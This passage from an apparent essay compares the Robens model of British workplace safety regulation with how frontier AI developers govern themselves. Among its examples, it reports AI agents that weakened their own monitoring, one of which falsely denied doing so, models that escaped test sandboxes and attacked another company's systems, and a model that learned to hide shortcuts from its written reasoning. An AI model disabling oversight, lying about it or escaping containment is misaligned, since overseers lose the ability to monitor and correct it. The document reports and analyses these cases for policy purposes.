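Spence judged that the system created after the Robens Report deserves part of the credit for the fall in injuries and deaths. This is reasonable, though the share could be large or small. Löfstedt found little peer-reviewed research on the direct effect of safety law on injuries and relied more on what employers said. In one survey, almost 70 per cent of businesses named legal obligations among their three main reasons for managing safety, while 24 per cent named experience of accidents.

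This is good evidence that law influences employers, and it counts against leaving safety to their goodwill. It does not show that broad duties work better than detailed rules. To show that, we would need to know what would have happened if Parliament had kept the old Acts, extended them to the unprotected workers and paid for more inspectors, and no country tried that.

National figures also show little about how managers used their new freedom. Dawson, Clinton and colleagues (1988) investigated this in *Safety at Work: The Limits of Self-Regulation*, using case studies in the chemical industry, construction and commerce. A chemical company usually has permanent sites, specialist staff and an expensive plant to protect. A building site may last only months and involve many contractors, each of whom can assume that somebody else is managing the danger. Shops have fewer serious accidents to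 attract a board's attention.

Recent death rates are consistent with the worry that self-regulation suits some kinds of work better than others. Over the five years to March 2026, the rate was about five times the average in construction and 21 times in farming, forestry and fishing. The self-employed died at about three times the rate of employees. Much of these differences reflects the danger of the work, but HSE finds that the self-employed generally have higher death rates than employees even within the same industry. A roofer working alone has no safety adviser, safety representative or manager, and so lacks most of what the committee thought would make a firm regulate itself.

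### Occupational disease

Accidents now cause a very small share of work-related deaths. HSE estimates that about 13,000 people a year die of lung disease and cancer because of past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust. That is roughly 100 times the number of workers killed in accidents.

The clearest case is mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. It killed 2,146 people in 2024, compared with an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020, according to the British Safety Council's *Britain records lowest ever annual worker fatalities, HSE statistics show* (2026). Because the disease can take decades to develop, many of these people inhaled asbestos before the Act or in its early years. Their deaths are a poor measure of how well the law works now, which is why Spence left such diseases out of the analysis.

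For other illnesses, the main source is a household survey that asks people whether work has made them ill. By this measure, the rate of work-related illness fell by 28 per cent between 1990 and 2019/20, or 1.2 per cent a year, with no improvement after about 2010. Disorders of the muscles and joints halved, while stress, depression and anxiety rose by 131 per cent. Design & Build UK's *HSE Publishes 2025 Safety Statistics* (2026) reports that 1.9 million people had a work-related illness in 2024/25, including 964,000 with stress, depression or anxiety.

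The rise in stress is hard to interpret. People are more willing to report it than they were in 1990, and more of them work in health care, education and public administration, where it is common. In a 2013 European survey, 1.9 per cent of British workers had taken time off for a work-related health problem, compared with 3.7 per cent across the European Union. Spence had no figures from before the Act and no trends from other countries for comparison, so did not judge whether the Act had improved health.

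Self-regulation probably works less well for disease than for accidents. A firm that waits for harm before it acts may wait twenty years, by which time the worker has left and the firm may have closed. Employers also bear less of the cost of disease. Löfstedt cites a study of occupational asthma in which employers bore 3 per cent of the cost, the state 48 per cent and the people with asthma 49 per cent. Reducing stress may require more staff or lower targets, which employers are likely to resist more than fitting a guard to a machine.

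The Robens committee paid little attention to industrial disease. Spence points out that its discussion of statistics gave the subject a single paragraph. Yet illness accounted for 22.1 million lost working days in 2010/11, five times as many as injuries.

### The charge of regulatory failure

In 2022 Phil James and David Walters, who have studied workplace safety for decades, published *Work and Health: 50 Years of Regulatory Failure*. They trace the failure to the committee's belief that employers and workers largely share an interest in safety. In their view, this belief led the law to treat safety as a technical matter for managers and to neglect how low pay, insecure contracts and intense work damage people's health. They also argue that management standards encourage firms to produce paperwork, and that the decline of unions and inspection has left workers with little say. They want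 stronger collective rights, and suggest merging safety inspectors with those who enforce other employment law.

In *Work and Health*, a review of the book, Brodie (2025) found its account of the state's unwillingness to protect workers convincing, but remarked that it would be surprising if a system did not need reform after fifty years, whatever the faults of the original report.

James and Walters are most persuasive about health, where improvement has been slow and the committee's model has obvious weaknesses. "Regulatory failure" is too strong a term for a period in which the rate of fatal accidents fell by almost 90%, even if the Act caused only some of that fall. If low pay makes people ill, a higher minimum wage may help more than any safety law.

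In March 2011 ministers asked Löfstedt to look for ways to reduce the burden of safety law on business. He examined about 200 sets of regulations and 53 approved codes, received more than 250 submissions, and concluded that there was no case for radical change. Most employers thought the law broadly right. He found that the main problem was how people applied it. Some firms were writing or buying long documents that covered every conceivable risk, sometimes at the expense of controlling the serious ones. He also heard the Robens committee's old complaint that there was too much regulation, and recommended merging regulations for particular industries to reduce their number by about 35 per cent.

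This is a strong answer to people who want to cut the law back, especially as it came from a review that ministers had set up to find savings. It is a weaker answer to James and Walters, because Löfstedt's terms of reference did not extend to new regulation. He could conclude that the existing rules were worth keeping, but he did not explore proposals such as a specific safety duty on company directors and could not judge whether workers needed more protection.

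### New Zealand and Pike River

New Zealand's Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992 followed the British model and made employers responsible for finding and controlling their own hazards. But the inspectorate was weak, and workers had little formal representation. Parliament added a general system for worker participation only in 2002.

On 19 November 2010 methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine, on the west coast of New Zealand's South Island, and 29 men died. A royal commission reported in 2012 that methane had reached explosive levels 21 times in the mine's last 48 days of operation, according to the company's own records. The company, which was behind on production and short of money, kept mining. The government's inspectors had assumed that it was complying with the law, despite plenty of evidence that it was not.

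The company therefore had the information that self-regulation depends on, but did not act on it. Strong safety representatives, or an inspector with the time and expertise to read the gas records, might have stopped the work. A single disaster cannot prove that either would have, and Piper Alpha exploded despite regular inspections. But the official inquiries after Pike River blamed the weak inspectorate and the lack of worker involvement as well as the company.

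New Zealand set up a new regulator, WorkSafe, in 2013. It replaced the 1992 Act with the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, which strengthened workers' participation and gave company directors personal duties. The country kept the general duties but also wrote more detailed regulations for mines.

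## Whether frontier AI developers have the competence the model assumed

Firms break safety law for different reasons, so a system that works with one kind of firm may fail with another. Robert Baldwin, the lawyer who thought the Robens committee starry-eyed, sorted firms into four types, by whether they are well or ill intentioned and well or ill informed. Black (2001), in *Managing Discretion*, matches two of these types to categories from an earlier classification by Kagan and Scholz. Well-intentioned and well-informed firms are "political citizens", who normally obey the law but may break a rule they think unreasonable. Well-intentioned but ill-informed firms are "organisationally incompetent", meaning that their internal controls are weak or they do not know what the law requires.

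The Robens model suits well-intentioned firms. The well-informed ones can regulate themselves, and the rest can learn from inspectors, codes of practice and better-run competitors. Inspectors have generally seen firms as well-intentioned too. According to Black, most studies found that officials blamed breaches on ignorance and incompetence more often than on deliberate intent. But a 1983 study found that officers who preferred to cooperate with firms also tended to blame breaches on causes that cooperation could fix, so their opinion is not entirely independent evidence of why firms break the rules.

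Whatever a firm's intentions, advice can help it only if somebody else is better informed.

### Spreading the methods of the best firms

The Robens committee assumed that at least some firms were already competent to manage safety. It complained in paragraphs 47 to 50 of its report that too few firms used existing methods such as hazard analysis, safety audits and formal clearance of new equipment. Its members heard a lecture on "damage control" in a steelworks, and noted that many techniques had been developed, mainly in North America. They concluded in paragraph 72 that the problem was how to raise other firms to the standards of the best. "To spread good practice is one of the functions of social legislation," they wrote in paragraph 69, when discussing how employers should consult workers.

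The committee assumed that people mostly understood the hazards, that the best firms already had good ways to control them, and that what remained was to spread those methods. This was a fair description of falls, presses and solvent fires. Even at Flixborough, people outside the works understood the danger of the bent pipe.

The committee may have trusted the best firms too easily, because a company can write a very good safety policy and still leave hazards such as holes in the floor. One of the two written policies the committee named as "excellent examples" belonged to the British Steel Corporation. A few months after the report came out, a sixth worker died at British Steel's Anchor project.

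### Small firms and contractors

Good methods spread slowly to small British firms. These firms were worse than average at reporting accidents, and HSE eventually gave them a template for their safety policies. *Risk Regulation, Management*, a review of how British regulators and managers control risk, notes that ambitious management systems can cause problems for small and medium-sized firms without in-house expertise. But Blackburn, drawing on three research projects on small firms, argues that their owner-managers respond to regulation in different ways.

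Contracting creates a different problem, because each firm may know its own trade without any of them knowing the whole job. The contractor's employee who was burned at Octel's plant was repairing a tank that Octel understood better than he did. Building sites have the same problem because they use many contractors. Black reports that inspectors often regarded construction sites, scaffolders and contractors as uncooperative. Many of these businesses were short-lived or moved around, so inspectors had little chance to teach them.

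Frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, have few of these handicaps. They are large and rich, and they employ many of the leading specialists in their field. If they lack the competence the committee relied on, it must be for a different reason. The comparison with the firms of 1972 is an analogy, and it works better on some points than on others.

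### What developers know that regulators do not

A factory inspector who has visited a hundred print shops probably knows more about solvent fires than the owner of any one of them, so the Robens committee could expect inspectors to advise firms. Most of the knowledge about frontier AI is inside the companies that develop it.

The best evidence comes from the dealings between METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from AI systems that do AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* observes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's own tests of research ability, its monitoring for signs of faster progress and an internal survey about the use of its models. In its review that May, METR (2026) found that the report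 did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

Anthropic gave METR much more access in the autumn, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. A government that relied on published documents therefore could not check METR's estimate.

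Anthropic was not sure of its own position either. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report put the best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

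The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters for safety, but companies use thresholds to decide when to take extra precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

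So developers do know more than any regulator, but the Robens model also depends on firms knowing enough to control the danger.

### How well anyone understands the hazards

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

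Another surprise came during internal tests of hacking ability, when OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but that nobody had told the models to attack that target.

A mistake at Google shows how an attempt to improve a model's behaviour can make it harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4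 per cent. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the text would have thought the model was improving, just as a factory that fined workers for reporting accidents would look safer in its accident records.

Google found the error, measured its effect and gave it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. This was competent investigation of the kind the committee wanted from firms. But the error shows that a reasonable-looking safety measure can backfire when engineers apply it in slightly the wrong place.

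These failures differ from Flixborough, where Nypro's managers could have found the answer in a manual or by telephoning an engineer. When OpenAI cannot explain why an agent switched off its monitoring, there may be nobody else who can. Ordinary security practice can help a good deal with more familiar AI hazards, such as thieves stealing a model from a company's computers. The hazards developers find hardest to explain come from the models' own behaviour.

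### Good practice and AI safety cases

HSE usually judges what is reasonably practicable by recognised good practice, which exists only where an industry has used precautions long enough for people to learn which ones work.

Frontier AI has the beginnings of such a practice. Several developers have adopted safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these frameworks share: developers say when they will test their models, try to bring out a model's full abilities in those tests, and set conditions for halting development. But METR also stresses that each policy takes a distinct approach. Approaches may differ even within one company, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the company's other main safety document may define catastrophic risk differently.

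Agreement among developers would not be enough to make a practice good, because they could all run the same test and miss the same dangerous ability. People came to trust power press guards because accidents fell after firms fitted them, but no comparable record exists for precautions against a catastrophe that has not happened.

Some developers have turned to the safety case, which the offshore industry uses for its largest hazards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its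 results. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI safety cases can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company had begun to put this into practice. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. These reviews resemble the hold points at a nuclear site, where work stops until the regulator agrees that it can continue, except that OpenAI itself gives the permission.

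The other difficulty is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list in advance every context in which it will be used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. An oil platform stands in one place and does one job, whereas the same model may write software and answer medical questions. A safety case is easier to make for training, where the developer controls the surroundings, which may be why OpenAI started there.

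### The cost-risk calculation without agreed probabilities

When there is no good practice to follow, a regulator has to weigh cost against risk. *Risk Regulation, Management* describes the limits within which HSE does this. HSE has suggested that a worker's risk of death should not exceed about 1 in 1,000 a year, whatever it costs to reduce it. A risk to the public of 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the firm must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

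All of this requires an estimate of the probability of disaster. Suppose that delaying a new model's release would cost a developer £500 million and halve the risk that the model causes a disaster killing 100,000 people. At HSE's current figure of £2,264,000 for each death, the loss from the disaster would be £226.4 billion. The table applies a multiple of ten for gross disproportion, the highest that HSE's nuclear specialists use.

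| Probability of the disaster without the delay | Value of halving it | Spending limit | Must the developer delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £1.13 billion | £11.3 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | £11.3 million | £113 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £113,200 | £1.13 million | No |

The answer changes at a probability of about 1 in 2,264. Nobody can say confidently whether the probability for a frontier model is above or below that, and informed people could easily disagree by more than the hundredfold difference between the first two rows. The assumptions that the delay would halve the risk and that 100,000 people would die are no more certain. A developer cannot use accident rates from the rest of its industry, as the workshop in the earlier example could.

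Developers tend to avoid the problem by describing acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model with high capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Describing the risk in words is honest, since a precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has, but it gives outsiders nothing to check the decision against.

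Under its principles for uncertain risks, HSE gives more weight to a harm's consequences as the likelihood becomes less certain, and more weight to the worst case as the consequences become less certain. It also tests how much its conclusions depend on its assumptions. For frontier AI, these principles clearly favour caution, but they do not show how much is enough, and if the worst case is bad enough, they could justify almost any expense.

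In a British court, the uncertainty would count against the developer, because section 40 would require it to prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate. But before a case reaches court, the uncertainty helps the developer, because the developer makes the first decision and no regulator can show that it got the calculation wrong.

### Learning from small accidents

Engineers often learn to control a hazard without a good theory of it, by studying minor failures as Heinrich recommended.

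AI developers have plenty of minor failures to study. OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misbehaviour by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Few factories in the 1960s would have stopped production for that long because of an accident that injured nobody. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment.

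Even in ordinary industry, companies can learn only a limited amount from small accidents. *Risk Regulation, Management* points out that company-wide quality programmes may fail to detect the complex chains of hidden faults that lead to disasters. A refinery can cut its slips and falls to almost nothing while a pressure vessel corrodes. The same review describes a choice between anticipating risks and learning by trial and error. Trial and error often works better, but some risks are so severe that society may be unwilling to wait and see.

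AI developers may also find it harder to learn from failures. Power presses changed slowly, so what inspectors learned from accidents at them still applied years later. A developer may replace its best model within months, and the new one may fail in ways the old one could not. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is right, the time available to learn from each model is shrinking. Developers also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. At Buncefield, a gauge stuck by accident and hid the rising petrol, but some of the failures at OpenAI and Google weakened or misled the monitoring itself. Developers may therefore be least likely to see the worst incidents.

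Investigating near misses still makes a developer safer, and when a model causes trouble in a test, the developer gets a kind of warning that asbestos workers never had. But nobody knows whether such warnings will be early and clear enough to prevent a severe accident.

### The case that developers are competent enough

In paragraph 45, the committee asked firms for awareness that safety matters, clear responsibility and methodical assessment, but not complete knowledge. On paper, the leading AI developers meet these conditions better than most British firms did in 1972. Their chief executives talk about the dangers in public, their frameworks set out who decides what, and they test new models at length. OpenAI's willingness to publish failures it cannot explain is also a sign of competence, since a badly run company would be less likely to notice them.

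Developers have also begun to let outside organisations check their work from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, and procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. This could correct some of a company's blind spots about its own product. METR has already had extensive access at Anthropic, where it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models it considered were low.

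Defenders of the developers can also argue that a government department might not do better. To write detailed rules for training AI models, it would have to get most of its information from the companies, and its rules might be out of date before they took effect. The committee made much the same complaint about the Chemical Works Regulations of 1922.

This is a good argument for letting developers design the precautions, but a much weaker one for letting them decide when the precautions are good enough, because that decision depends on the size of a risk they cannot yet measure. Workplace law had a similar problem with industrial disease, where the committee's model did worst. In Baldwin's terms, frontier developers are ill informed about some of the hazards they create, even though they are much better informed than everyone else. An ordinary ill-informed firm can take advice, but these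 companies have no better-run industry from which to learn about those hazards.

### Principles first and rules later

If developers know more than regulators but not enough, the law has to allow for ignorance on both sides. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest how it might do so in *From Principles to Rules*, which compares high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a requirement to test models by a particular procedure. The trade-offs are much the same as those between goal-setting and prescriptive law, though they add that rules encourage box-ticking and that principles cost more to enforce.

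They recommend starting mainly with principles, while regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply and governments urgently build up their own expertise. The law should probably become more specific over time, though some requirements could be rules from the start.

The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which they set out openly:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
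- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The events of 2026 support the assumptions about poorly understood risks, early practices and limited access. The last assumption is also reasonable, and it distinguishes frontier AI developers from the small firms that needed a template from HSE.

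The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge what developers do. METR's reviews suggest that outsiders can find serious weaknesses in a developer's argument even if they could not train a frontier model. But METR needed confidential data to reach some of its conclusions, and it employs specialists whom a government might struggle to hire. A regulator without similar access and staff would have to take the developer's word for most things, even if Parliament had phrased the principle well.

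Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar starting point to the Robens committee's, for almost the opposite reason. The committee wanted the law to set goals because good methods existed and the right one varied from workplace to workplace, so firms needed freedom to choose among proven precautions. Schuett and colleagues want principles because nobody yet knows which methods are good. AI developers are therefore running experiments, and other people may bear the consequences if one goes wrong, so the case for supervising developers while they work is stronger.

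In paragraph 146, the committee favoured regulations for clear and stable problems, a test that would still allow a few rules now. A ban on live internet access during frontier training would be easy to state and fairly easy to check, and one major developer already trains without it. The ban might need revising within a year or two, far sooner than a rule about guarding a power press, so officials would have to understand the technology well enough to know when to revise it.

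## Whether frontier AI developers have the goodwill the model assumed

Self-regulation depends on companies being willing to control dangers as well as knowing how. The Robens committee thought most employers were willing. In the Robens Report, it attributed the typical breach to carelessness, ignorance or poor supervision (paragraph 261), and it could not believe that a responsible employer would ignore a genuine problem found by a safety representative (paragraph 65). It accepted that some employers would always be indifferent, and it wanted the law to deal with them quickly (paragraph 254).

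The committee also thought that preventing accidents saved employers money. In paragraph 49 it recommended techniques that would show managers the full cost of their accidents, and in paragraph 419 it said employers "cannot afford to overlook" the economic return from prevention. Its evidence came from a few trades. Employers in the soap and candle trades, for instance, put the cost of an accident that kept someone off work at between £50 and £350, and the training board for shipbuilding put that industry's total at £9 million a year. Neither figure shows whether preventing the accidents would have cost less.

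Goodwill can mean an attitude or an incentive. Managers may care about safety even when it costs them money, or they may not care but still prevent fires because a fire would ruin the business. The committee expected managers in most workplaces to have both. At frontier AI developers, concern for safety is easier to find than a financial incentive to prevent harm.

### Companies that warn about their own products

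In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety rules. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for AI development to slow down.

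Apathy does not describe frontier AI developers well. The Robens committee thought people grew careless because few saw a serious accident, but AI executives often talk about disasters that have never happened.

However, public warnings are not very strong evidence of a good attitude, because they can also help the company. A company that warns that its model is dangerously capable is also telling customers that the model is capable, and a law that binds every developer also binds the company's rivals. How companies act when safety conflicts with their own interests is a better test.

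Anthropic did well on one such test in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had escaped the test environment. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. By contrast, the cladding manufacturers hid bad test results before the Grenfell fire. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

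The causes of the incidents fit paragraph 261 quite well. Anthropic's models got out because of a mistake in the settings meant to isolate the test network. OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. These look like oversights rather than reckless indifference, though companies in less of a hurry might not have made them.

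### Who bears the harm

British employers bear about a fifth of the cost of workplace injuries and illness. A frontier AI developer may bear an even smaller share of the harm its models cause, because most of the people at risk have no connection with the company. For example, OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

The developer does bear some costs. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tightening the security of its research had led to "great cost and delays", and that its new monitoring needed roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company told journalists that it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers. But much of this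 is the cost of preventing accidents. OpenAI's willingness to pay it is evidence of goodwill, though the cost is large enough to raise the worry that the company has an incentive to take fewer precautions.

An extreme catastrophe would harm a developer's own staff and business along with everyone else, as a flood does in a coal mine. This gives developers a strong reason to avoid the worst outcomes, but the reason weakens if executives believe a rival will build the same model anyway.

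In paragraph 308, the committee wanted the authorities to directly control operations in which one accident could kill many members of the public, rather than rely on goodwill.

### Competition between developers

The committee knew that competition could discourage firms from improving safety. It observed in paragraph 77 that progressive employers wanted whole industries to raise their standards together, so that no firm had to fear losing business to a less careful one.

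In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) treats competitive pressure as the central problem of AI safety. A developer that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who fund the computing power for its next model.

Suppose two developers each have a model ready and could spend two more months testing it. The table shows one developer's expected profit in each case, after subtracting the expected cost of accidents to that developer. The other developer's figures are the same.

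| | Rival tests for two more months | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for two more months | £1.0 billion | £0.6 billion |
| Company releases now | £1.2 billion | £0.9 billion |

The company earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore release, even if both are careful and honest. They earn £0.9 billion each, although they would have earned £1 billion each if both had kept testing.

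The result depends on the figures. If customers left companies that had accidents, a company might earn less than £1 billion by releasing first, and would then do better to keep testing, provided its rival did too. Thomas gives no estimate of what a delay costs, so the best evidence comes from people inside the companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said it made little sense for Anthropic to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

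A rule that bound every developer would change the calculation, which is one reason a company might sincerely want regulation. OpenAI also plans to work with other developers on voluntary standards, much as the committee recommended for British industries. But a voluntary standard does not bind a company that refuses to adopt it. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for managing risk, but the forum has no legal authority over its members. Thomas wants Congress to make membership compulsory and put a government agency in charge of the forum, a system the United States already uses for stockbrokers.

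Even a compulsory American body would not cover Chinese developers. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

### Liability and investors

If developers had to pay for all the harm their models caused, they would have a much stronger incentive to prevent it. American courts can already make a company pay for harm caused by its negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how this might apply to AI. In one of its hypothetical cases, a model writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. The attack on Hugging Face two years later also began in a test that the developer had failed to contain.

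They add that courts usually treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers adopt monitoring like OpenAI's, a company without it will find it harder to defend a negligence claim. Liability could therefore spread good practice without new law.

It works much less well for the worst harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth £500 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost £5 trillion:

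1. The expected harm is £500 million (£5 trillion ÷ 10,000).
2. The company can lose at most £500 billion, so its own expected loss is at most £50 million.
3. A precaution that removed the risk would be worth £500 million to society, but the company would have a financial reason to pay for it only if it cost less than £50 million.

Even this assumes the victims would win. Someone who loses money to a hacker may never find out that the hacker used AI, and a case can take years to reach judgment. Insurance would not fill the gap either. Thomas points out that private insurers, even when they pool their resources, offer nuclear operators policies of only $500 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability is a useful addition to regulation but cannot replace it.

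The Robens committee had doubts about liability even for ordinary accidents. Employers had insurance, so they almost never paid damages themselves, and their premiums depended mainly on the type of work rather than their own record. The committee was more interested in the German system, in which a firm with a poor record could pay up to four times the basic rate of contribution.

The Robens Committee also heard that fear of being sued made managers and workers less willing to tell investigators what had happened (paragraph 436). AI developers may face the same problem, since an incident report that helps other companies avoid an accident also helps anyone who wants to sue. Heavier liability might therefore make developers more careful but less open.

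Investors can also weaken a company's commitment to safety. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that developers would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because investors funding billion-dollar training runs would not accept lower returns. Their prediction appears in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

Anthropic has tried to limit this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

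This should make it harder for shareholders to force Anthropic to release a model early. But Anthropic still needs investors' money, and the structure makes safety depend heavily on the goodwill of the directors and trustees. The trust already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise.

### Changes to safety commitments

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" in the past two years, but gave no examples. Gallagher describes cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using records from the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

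Anthropic's case is the clearest. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised either to put matching safeguards in place or to pause if a model reached a certain capability. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His argument is serious, because a company that must stop work if a test shows danger has a reason to find the test inconclusive. But Anthropic could have reduced that pressure by letting someone else judge the tests, so Thomas's view that competition left the company "no choice" goes too far.

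In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Gallagher, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend). OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

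The critics seem to have the stronger argument. OpenAI's general promise in the framework, to reduce the risks sufficiently before deploying a High-capability model, has no exception for models that cannot work independently for long. But OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, so no outsider could settle the dispute before the release.

Six months later OpenAI applied the same framework much more strictly. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI slowed Astra's development even though it had not established that the model was at that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

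The evidence against Google is weaker. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the release it introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model. That may be right, but Google had promised to evaluate the system and says it did.

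ARI's claim is therefore right about Anthropic, probably right about OpenAI and unproven for Google. The most obvious breach was by xAI, which is probably not one of ARI's three companies. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test, and argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

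Gallagher also criticises Anthropic for writing a separate and much thinner document to satisfy California's law on frontier AI, while its more detailed policy remained voluntary. OpenAI likewise has one document for its legal obligations and another that includes practices beyond them. Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise binding commitments. Separate documents may also let companies promise more than they would if a court could enforce every word. But a company can withdraw its voluntary promises when they become burdensome, as Anthropic did.

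Paragraph 261 does not describe these cases well. A supervisor who forgets to replace a guard may need only training or a reminder. Senior people at Anthropic, however, knew what their policy required and decided to change it, so an inspector's advice would probably have made little difference.

### The training pauses of 2026

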